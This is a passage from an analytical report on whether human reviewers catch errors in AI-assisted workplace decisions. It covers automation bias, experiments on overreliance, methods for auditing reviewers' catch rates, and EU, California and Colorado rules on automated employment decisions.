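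Checking can also be harder than doing the work. An employer typically adopts a prediction system because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

Lack of time makes these problems worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving each case as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. An officer with 100 files to sign in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. The fall in human code review at the company with the doubling target shows how a growing queue can reduce checking even when reviewers are willing to do it.

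Some reviewers lack the information they need. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full while the cooling water drained away. They thought there was too much water and shut off the pumps that would have cooled the core. An officer who sees only an AI summary of a claim is in a similar position if the summary leaves out a letter that would decide the claim.

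Other reviewers have the information they need but can't easily reject the AI's suggestion. *From Tool to Agent* contrasts clinicians, who were expected to evaluate and override AI suggestions, with workers in management settings, who had to justify departing from them. A busy reviewer will approve doubtful cases if approving takes one click but refusing requires a form and an awkward conversation.

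Reviewers may be blamed when an automated system fails, even if they had limited control over it. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and ran it. After the Three Mile Island accident, early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

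Green gives a more recent example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and commanding officer faced discipline.

Outsiders may blame the person anyway. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people hold someone more responsible merely because that person is working with AI, even when this is unwarranted.

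### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can fail and can also cause harm. The argument is based on a survey of 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals on algorithms in government. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others let officials depart from an algorithm's advice, or require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

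Suppose an agency wants to use an algorithm that critics consider biased or inaccurate. It calms them by promising that an official will make the final decision, then adopts the system. If officials can't reliably catch the errors, the public suffers the harm the critics feared, and the agency can blame the official who approved the decision. Without the promise, the agency might have had to improve the algorithm or give it up.

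Green's clearest example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court let judges consider the score when sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. But courts have no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if it does change sentences, defendants can't rely on the court's reassurance. An insurer has the same problem if it tells investors that AI improves its decisions but tells customers that people make them.

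Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, instead of relying on individual reviewers. The justification would include evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

People do sometimes catch errors. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many mistakes by a tool for screening reports of child neglect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) therefore examines how the system's technical design, the reviewer and the working environment affect whether oversight works. An employer can change all three, at least to some extent.

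The kind of decision also matters. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which reviewers can't check when they make the decision. A claims officer, however, can compare a refusal with the policy, and a developer can run the code. Review is more likely to work in such cases, but this still needs to be tested.

*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that a machine's flaws aren't enough to justify human oversight, because people are flawed too, and that supporters must show that involving people leads to better outcomes. This partly supports Green, but the same standard applies to Green's alternative. Agencies may write self-serving justifications that few members of the public read, and Green offers little evidence that the process would prevent more errors than the reviewers do.

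Green's argument is therefore strongest against employers who assume that review works, and much weaker against those who measure how many errors their reviewers catch and withdraw the system if they catch too few. Even perfect reviewers couldn't justify a system with an objectionable purpose, such as monitoring staff in ways no employer should.

### Presenting AI as an employee

Some companies now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues say leaders hope this will make the technology feel less foreign to staff or signal ambition to investors. Their team, which included Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from the consulting firm BCG, tested how this practice affects human review.

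*Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, by Krass, describes an experiment in which researchers recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance in the United States, Canada and the European Union, and obtained 813 reliable responses. Everyone received the same five documents, which contained errors, and had 20 minutes to review as many as possible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that the documents were produced by an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

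Across the whole sample, labelling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference to how well people reviewed its work. But among the 23% of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, managers found about 16% fewer errors when they thought the work came from an AI employee, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which describes the July 2026 paper.

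BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a May article in Harvard Business Review, gives an earlier and more alarming account of the experiment. It reports an 18% fall and omits that the result depended on the employer. The July figure is the better one to use, but it comes from a small group. If 23% of the 813 worked for companies that put AI on the chart, that is about 187 people, or roughly 62 for each label. The experiment assigned labels at random but not employers, and those companies may differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show that adding an agent to the chart would make an ordinary company's managers careless.

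The managers also felt less responsible under the AI-employee label. According to the May account, the share of accountability they assigned to themselves fell by 9 percentage points, and the share they assigned to the AI rose by 8. O'Donnell (2026) reports in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* that managers were 44% more likely under the AI-employee label than under the AI-tool label to pass questionable work to another manager for review instead of trusting their own corrections. Wiles suggests that they saw the agent's mistakes as the problem of whoever had brought it in.

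How often reviewers ask for a second review depends heavily on who pays for it, so frequent requests don't necessarily show caution. Krass reports that in the control group, 98% asked for an additional review when it was free and 45% when it was costly. An employer that makes second reviews free to request may get many requests from people who barely did the first review.

Managers who dealt with AI labelled as an employee did not report a greater intention to use AI either. They reported 7% more concern that it would replace them and 10% less trust in how their company would deploy it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). An employer that requires staff to use AI therefore has little to gain from calling it an employee.

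Wiles recommends that a named person own every agent and answer for its mistakes. That would deal with managers who think errors are someone else's problem, but an owner who can't change the agent or switch it off would be blamed for mistakes they couldn't prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a stricter condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed for autonomous weapons: the system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it.

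### Which measures reduce overreliance

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Researchers have tried to reduce it with cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people and make them think before they can accept an answer.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared several of these on AI-assisted writing. They recruited 214 people online and gave each five tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans, such as omitting an essential step, and the drafts based on those plans repeated the error.

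Participants first judged how ready the work was. One group then had to identify what the AI had assumed at one step of its plan. A second group had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and the control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then judged the work again and wrote feedback on it.

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and significantly less often than those who answered the what-if question. But neither group differed significantly from people who clicked "Proceed" after correction for multiple comparisons. Answering both questions brought no significant benefit. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, so staff preferences aren't a reliable basis for choosing between such prompts.

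A regression in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the raw results. It shows the question about assumptions cutting the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no question. But it also reverses the raw order of all four groups and makes people look more accurate on the faulty tasks than on the sound ones. A likely explanation is that it counted inaccurate answers where it should have counted accurate ones. If so, it favours the question about assumptions over no question. Until someone confirms that, the experiment is better evidence for choosing one question over another than for adding a question.

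The evidence is more encouraging for having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, cites experiments in which this improved the decisions that people and algorithms made together. But people who commit to a wrong answer may cling to it. In Almog's image-sorting experiment, workers who answered first could then switch to the AI's answer, yet they ended up less accurate than the AI.

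Forcing people to think can also annoy them. Ghosh and colleagues note that in a study by Buçinca and colleagues, the measures that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating.

| Measure | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the AI assumed | Reviewing AI plans and drafts | Less overreliance than the what-if question, but no clear gain over no question |
| Ask what would happen if a step changed | The same | No benefit found |
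| Ask both questions | The same | No clear benefit found |
| Answer before seeing the AI's answer | Decisions with algorithmic advice | Better decisions in some experiments |
| Show the AI's explanation | Decisions with algorithmic advice | No reliable benefit, and sometimes more trust in wrong answers |
| Train people to verify | Monitoring automated systems | Less automation bias, but it persists |
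| Call the AI a tool, not an employee | Reviewing HR and finance documents | More errors found, but only where AI was already on the organisation chart |

AI can make good staff perform worse even when they don't rely on it too much. *Generative AI in Action* reports a customer-service trial at Alibaba in which agents could edit or ignore the AI's drafts. Using the tool lowered customer ratings for the best fifth of agents, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. These agents followed the AI less than their colleagues did. Their performance seems to have fallen because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once. A compulsory question before each reply would probably have made the disruption worse.

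### Designing the job of reviewer

An employer can start by writing down the reviewer's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template that covers the reviewer's competence, discretion, responsibilities and place in the hierarchy. Its example is a hiring manager who has learned to interpret an AI suitability score and is allowed to ignore it. Filling in the template can expose contradictions, such as when a reviewer is free to reject the AI's answer but reports to a manager with a target for following it.

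The number of cases each reviewer receives should depend on how long a proper check takes. If a claims officer can read ten files a day, an insurer with 100 claims a day needs ten officers or a way to send fewer claims to each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends setting the level of oversight by the stakes. A person approves each case that is above a certain value or affects vulnerable people, and staff monitor the rest as a group. Whoever sets the officers' output targets must keep them within the number of files an officer can properly check.

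For the most serious decisions, the officer should record a provisional answer before the software shows the AI's answer. The software should keep that first answer, so that nobody can type "approve" as a placeholder and change it later without a record. Because the officer has to work through the whole file, this takes roughly as much work as before AI. It makes sense for a mortgage refusal but not for a routine reminder letter.

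Reviewers should also give reasons, whether they agree with the algorithm or override it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval only for overrides, which makes it easier to agree. An insurer could instead ask reviewers in every serious case to write one line naming the policy clause and the document behind their decision. Someone who hasn't opened the file will struggle to write it. The AI system shouldn't draft that line, because the reviewer could then approve the reason as quickly as the decision.

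Reviewers who refuse to approve the AI's answer need protection. The employer shouldn't count time spent on a justified refusal against their output targets. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* recommends safe channels for reporting near misses, and training in when to question, override or escalate an AI-supported decision. Reviewers who report an unsafe workload should also be able to stop signing off decisions until someone with the authority to reduce it replies. Otherwise they take the blame for a problem they have already reported.

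### Measuring the catch rate

An employer can test whether human review works by planting known errors among ordinary cases. Suppose an insurer plants 40 wrong AI recommendations among 2,000 claims that its officers review. If the officers find and correct 22 of the 40 errors, their catch rate is 55%.

With only 40 errors, luck has a large influence on the result. Wilson's formula for a 95% interval gives the range of true catch rates that fit the audit reasonably well:

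(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.55, n is the number of planted errors, 40, and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The result is 0.546 ± 0.147, or about 40% to 69%. Planting 160 errors instead would roughly halve the width of this range.

That is precise enough to show that the catch rate is above 20%, the break-even rate in the earlier example of when review pays. But an insurer that had set a minimum of 60% couldn't tell from this audit whether its officers had met it. The result also shows how much harm remains. If the AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, a 55% catch rate lets 90 through, and the interval allows for about 62 to 120.

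The audit's value depends on its planted errors, which should resemble mistakes the AI has really made, including serious ones, because officers will easily spot a misspelt name. The errors should also be rare, because officers who see one in every fifth file would probably check more carefully than they normally do. If the AI is normally wrong 2% of the time, 2,000 claims contain about 40 real errors, so planting 40 more doubles the rate. Officers should know that audits take place but not which files are involved, and the insurer must intercept the planted cases before any letter goes out.

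The formula also assumes that each error is equally likely to be found, independently of the others. If one officer missed most of them, or all the misses involved the same kind of claim, the interval understates the uncertainty.

An audit of this size is too small to rank individual officers fairly. Each officer sees about four planted errors, and one who catches 55% of errors in the long run will catch at most one of the four about a quarter of the time. Punishing that officer would create another crumple zone. When a catch rate is low, managers should first check the officers' workload and the information on their screens.

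### Why an override rate isn't enough

Many employers already count how often reviewers change the AI's answer, which costs less than an audit. Green notes that several official guidance documents treat very frequent agreement as a sign that the human check is a formality. But an override can also be a mistake. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

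Suppose that two teams each review 1,000 AI decisions, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 18 | 3 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 12 | 27 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors after review | 14 | 44 |

Each team overrides 30 decisions, but Team A reduces errors from 20 to 14, while Team B more than doubles them. The override rate counts useful and harmful changes together, but the value of review depends on how far the useful changes outnumber the harmful ones. A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers rarely need to override a very accurate system.

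The planted errors show what share of the AI's mistakes the officers catch, but not how many of its correct answers they wrongly change. The insurer can estimate this by having experienced staff decide a random sample of ordinary files without seeing the AI's answer or the officer's, and then examining the disagreements. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends such blind baselines, along with records of decision time, correction rate and the severity of errors. It also suggests checking whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups of people than for others.

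The same method can test a change to the review. An insurer could randomly assign half the files to officers who must give their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and plant errors in both halves. It would need about 90 planted errors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 55% to 75%. A small employer might take a year to plant that many, but could share the work with other employers that use the same system.

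## Legal limits on automated decisions

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written many rules on what an employer may let AI decide about a person, such as whether to dismiss an engineer. Whether an employer may require staff to use AI, and dismiss an engineer who refuses, depends mostly on general employment law, most of which predates chatbots.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

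The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as a dismissal or a refused loan does. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because few employees can freely refuse it.

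Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an employer can't avoid the limits on "solely" automated decisions just by having a manager click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case against Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

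Cases are harder to decide when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, the woman would have had nobody to question, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could claim that it hadn't decided anything. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court based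 its ruling on SCHUFA's real authority rather than the lender's formal authority.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose software scores employees, if the employers who buy it nearly always follow the scores. But the Court didn't say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it, and frequent agreement alone doesn't show that managers failed to check the scores.

In February 2025 the Court added a duty to explain automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the assessment had used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough.

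### The AI Act's duties on employers

The EU's AI Act differs by regulating the system as well as the decision. Annex III of the Act lists several uses of AI in employment as high-risk. These include systems for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and making decisions on promotion, dismissal or terms of work. The list also covers systems that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate their performance. A system that does only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk category, but not if it profiles individuals, so most software that scores employees will count as high-risk.

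Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also help people stay aware of automation bias.

Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation using the system, such as an employer) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives about the system before using it. An employer that sends a well-trained manager 200 recommendations a day would struggle to show that the manager had enough support. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an employer could document its compliance without knowing whether its reviewers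 find errors. A deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. On June 16, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them so that the necessary technical standards would be ready, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments are now in force, and the duties for Annex III systems start on December 2, 2027.

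The delay may last much longer for some employers. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the EU market by that date will fall under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using a largely unchanged dismissal tool from 2026 for years without taking on these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout, regardless of the software's age.

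The Act also bans some AI systems outright. Since February 2025, it has prohibited most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, even with human review.

### Platform workers

Couriers and drivers who get their work through an app have more specific protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or to end their contract. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. The people who oversee the system need the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. These rules also protect workers who are genuinely self-employed.

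Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so a courier generally can't rely on it in a dispute with a private platform until their country has passed that law. In a country that missed the deadline, the courier can still rely on the GDPR, which applies directly.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's first attempt at a similar rule, SB 7, would have required human review when software made decisions to fire or discipline workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025. In his veto message, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the bill that followed, Newsom agreed that automated systems could harm workers. But he objected that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools, and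 he thought it went too far in restricting the use of customer ratings. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reported that Newsom wanted to see how well the state's forthcoming privacy rules worked before enacting more legislation.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, in 2026. The Assembly passed it 53 to 14 on August 30, and the Senate gave final approval 28 to 10 the next day, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Newsom signed it on September 30, before the privacy rules he had wanted to assess took effect. The law, Chapter 859 of the 2026 statutes, applies from July 1, 2027.

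Under the Act's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision. The employer must also tell the disciplined or dismissed employee that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output.

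Suppose software scores warehouse staff on attendance. If a low score triggers a dismissal letter without anyone reviewing it, the employer relies solely on the software. If the score prompts a manager to open the file and the manager then agrees, the employer probably relies primarily on it. If a manager had already decided to dismiss someone after interviewing witnesses, and only then saw the score, the employer probably did neither. Many cases will fall between these examples, such as a score that counts for a third of a manager's assessment. The Act doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts that the courts will test its meaning.

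Corroboration may turn out to be a weak requirement, because the reviewer can use the same data that produced the output instead of personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee on protected leave as chronically absent. A reviewer who opens the personnel file will discover the leave, but one who only rereads the timecards will confirm the absences. The June draft of the bill would have required an "independent investigation", which is much harder to satisfy by rereading the same data.

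Legislators weakened other parts of the bill too. The June draft, whose registered opponents included Uber and Lyft, protected contractors as well as employees, but the final Act covers only employees. Legislators also removed workers' right to sue for damages, as successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act instead, although National Law Review expects that employees may try to bring claims under a separate state law that lets them enforce the labour code.

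An employer's incentive to comply depends on the chance of enforcement. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, it costs $120. An employer considering only that penalty would then save money on average by skipping the review if the chance of being penalised were below 24%. The employer could lose more than $500, however, because one dismissal could involve several violations and a court can add punitive damages and legal fees.

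Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which must show either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But the clause appears to contain a drafting error. It applies when the employer used the system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", a phrase that omits termination. "Deactivation" is left over from the draft that covered app-based contractors. An employer's lawyer could argue that the burden doesn't shift in a dismissal case, though termination is mentioned elsewhere in the same sentence, which suggests that legislators meant to include it.

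Newsom also signed two related laws. From January 2027, AB 1883 will bar employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer people's emotions, with an exception for safety. SB 951 will require employers to disclose in layoff notices when AI or other automation has replaced the jobs, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

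### California's privacy rules and Colorado's new law

California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before SB 947. They cover more kinds of decision, including hiring, but fewer employers. The rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of about $28 million or more, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

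The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a human reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the technology falls outside the rules. Otherwise, the business must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it produced its output, and usually offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

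Colorado's rules apply in many cases where a human makes the decision. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, with SB 26-189. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) explains that the new law drops the old one's duty of care, risk-management programme and impact assessments. The new law relies mainly on disclosure and covers any technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, but it need not replace human judgement.

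An employer in Colorado must announce that it uses automated decision-making technology. If someone then loses a job or a promotion, the employer has 30 days to explain the technology's part in the decision. The person can ask the employer to correct wrong data and to provide a meaningful human review, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". An employer that refuses a review because of cost or practicality must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

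Colorado's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may start later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the law in federal court. It has 28 days from the state's adoption of detailed rules on November 19, or until about December 17, to ask for an injunction. The state's attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Connecticut, Illinois, Texas and New York City also restrict automated employment decisions, so an employer with staff across the country can't write its procedures for one state alone.

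### Decisions reserved for clinicians

Health care has the clearest examples of laws that reserve a decision for people with particular qualifications. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, governs how health insurers use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical question, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The software can still gather information and make recommendations, but it must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups of patients.

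The Act therefore limits refusals much more than approvals, which fits the advice to list paying a claim and refusing it as separate decisions. It also means that the claims officer in the earlier examples would need a clinical licence to refuse a health claim on the grounds that the treatment isn't necessary, however carefully they read the file.

In 2026 California extended the principle from insurers to hospitals and clinics. AB 1979 bars them from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The state's chamber of commerce opposed an earlier version but dropped its opposition after legislators eased the oversight requirements and rewrote the liability provisions, CalChamber (2026) reported. Reserving a decision for a clinician ensures that someone qualified is responsible for it, but not that they have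 time to read the patient's notes.

### A dismissal approved in 30 seconds

Suppose software flags a warehouse worker for repeated absences and recommends dismissal. A manager with full authority to refuse reads the recommendation and approves it 30 seconds later. Nobody opens the personnel file, which shows the worker was on protected leave. Leaving aside the law on protected leave, which the employer has probably also broken, the rules on automated decisions would probably apply as follows.

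| Rule | Probable result |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The dismissal counts as an automated decision despite the click, and is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The system is high-risk, and the employer must show that the manager had the training, authority and support to oversee it |
| Platform Work Directive, if the worker used an app | A human must take the decision, and the platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks |
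| SB 947, from July 2027 | The manager corroborated nothing, so the employer may not use the recommendation |
| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | There was no real human involvement, so the duties on notice, access and appeal apply |
| Colorado's law, from January 2027 | The recommendation influenced the decision, so the employer must explain it within 30 days and consider a human review |

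No rule in the table makes a 30-second review unlawful in itself. If the manager had held a hearing the day before, read the file and then taken half a minute to record the result, the decision would probably comply with all of them. But a short review time is evidence that the manager considered nothing except the recommendation, and software logs make that time easy to prove. An employer that wants to defend its decisions should keep a record of what the manager read and why they agreed.

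This employer's manager looked only at the software's output. Under SB 947, if the employer admitted that it relied primarily on the software, it would have to send the worker a notice stating that a human corroborated the output, which would be false. If it sent no notice, it would have to argue that it didn't rely primarily on the software.

The remedies differ more than the duties do. Under the GDPR, the worker can complain to a regulator or claim compensation in court. Under California's privacy rules, the worker may be able to appeal to someone who can reverse the dismissal. SB 947 lets the worker complain to the Labor Commissioner and request a description of the data used, but gives no direct right to sue. In Colorado, the worker could ask for reconsideration and probably has a strong case for it, because reviewing a single file is a small burden compared with losing a job.

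### The case against these laws and the case for them

Employers mainly complain that the laws cover too much. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to legislators that the June draft of SB 947 would regulate even low-risk tools, expose small employers to costly litigation over any misstep, and discourage the development of software that could reduce bias. The objection about low-risk tools is weaker against the final Act, whose main duties apply only to discipline and dismissal. The objection about bias deserves more attention, since managers can be prejudiced too, and a rule that makes software riskier to use may leave more decisions to them.

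In Colorado, the dispute is about how to tell whether software influenced a decision. The October draft of the state's rules presumed that it did if the decision-maker saw the software's output and made a matching decision. The employer could rebut the presumption, but National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) notes that it would apply even to a manager who had interviewed every candidate for promotion and read all their files. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this "penalizes accuracy", because a manager who reaches the right answer independently will often agree with a good tool.

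The arithmetic supports Crenshaw. If a manager and a tool each get 90% of yes-or-no decisions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. They'll therefore agree in 82% of cases even if the manager ignores the tool, and the presumption would treat all of those decisions as influenced by the tool.

But without a presumption, a rejected candidate would have to prove what the manager was thinking, using records that only the employer holds. It seems fairer to ask the employer for the evidence, as long as a careful employer can supply it. A provisional decision that the manager recorded before seeing the tool's output would be good evidence. The draft accepted evidence of independent review as a rebuttal, but an employer should check how the adopted rules treat the presumption before relying on that.

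Crenshaw also asked for at least a year to comply, and objected to naming every source of personal data, including those used by a vendor's own suppliers. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted Colorado to exempt general-purpose AI tools when a human keeps full authority over the decision. That exemption would be risky if it required only formal authority, because the manager in the 30-second dismissal also had full authority.

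Unions argue that people's livelihoods shouldn't depend on a machine's mistakes. Lorena Gonzalez, who heads California's union federation, said that "we cannot have workplaces where humans are fired by AI". The coalition supporting SB 947 cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. That would be about 12% of all managers, though a survey by a careers website is a rough guide. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost a bonus as a result.

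The final Act gave the unions much less than the bill had proposed. The coalition had praised the bill for requiring independent corroboration and for stopping employers from acting on predictions of workers' behaviour. The Act requires less of the reviewer. If the company had disciplined a van driver over a near miss, a reviewer could have corroborated the penalty using the camera system's own data on the incident. The Act also bars employers from acting on predictions only in narrower cases, such as punishing a worker because software predicts they will exercise a legal right.

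Both sides assume that a human reviewer will improve the decision, but whether one does depends on the conditions for effective review. If Green is right about oversight rules, an Act that accepts weak corroboration could help an employer defend a system it should have withdrawn.

### Whether an employer may make staff use AI

None of these laws gives employees a general right to refuse to use AI at work. In the United States, most private employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't prohibit, which is why Coinbase could fire engineers for not setting up a coding assistant. In much of Europe, employers need a valid reason to dismiss someone and must follow a fair procedure, but they can usually tell staff which tools to use.

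The AI Act came closest to regulating mandates directly with its duty on AI literacy. Article 4 originally required employers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff using AI on their behalf understood it well enough. That duty would have helped someone whose employer demanded 200 queries a month and provided no training, but the 2026 amendments softened it. Even the original version covered only how well prepared staff were to use AI, not whether they had to use it.

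Older laws limit AI mandates indirectly. An employer may have to make an exception for a disabled employee who can't use the tool or, in the United States, for one with a sincere religious objection. It can't order staff to paste customers' data into a chatbot if that would break privacy law. Under the GDPR, records of each person's AI use are personal data, so an employer that collected them for billing or security isn't automatically free to reuse them in performance reviews. Consultation rights and professional duties can also restrict a mandate.

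A mandate to use AI can also cause managers to trigger the rules on automated decisions by accident. A manager told to use AI for everything might paste an employee's file into a general chatbot and ask whether to dismiss the employee. Under SB 947, the reply could count as the output of an automated decision system, because it is a recommendation that assists a human decision. Under the AI Act, an employer that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties as well as its own. Colorado's law, by contrast, excludes general-purpose language models if nobody has configured or marketed them for such decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. An employer that requires AI use should therefore tell managers plainly which decisions about people the requirement doesn't cover.

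The AI-specific rules in the EU, California and Colorado therefore deal far more with automated decisions than with compulsory AI use. For example, if a company in California dismissed an engineer mainly because a dashboard scored her AI use as inadequate, SB 947 would require a human to corroborate the score. That person could do so by confirming that the engineer sent 40 queries instead of the required 200. The Act doesn't require the quota itself to be reasonable.

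## Consultation, bargaining and professional duties

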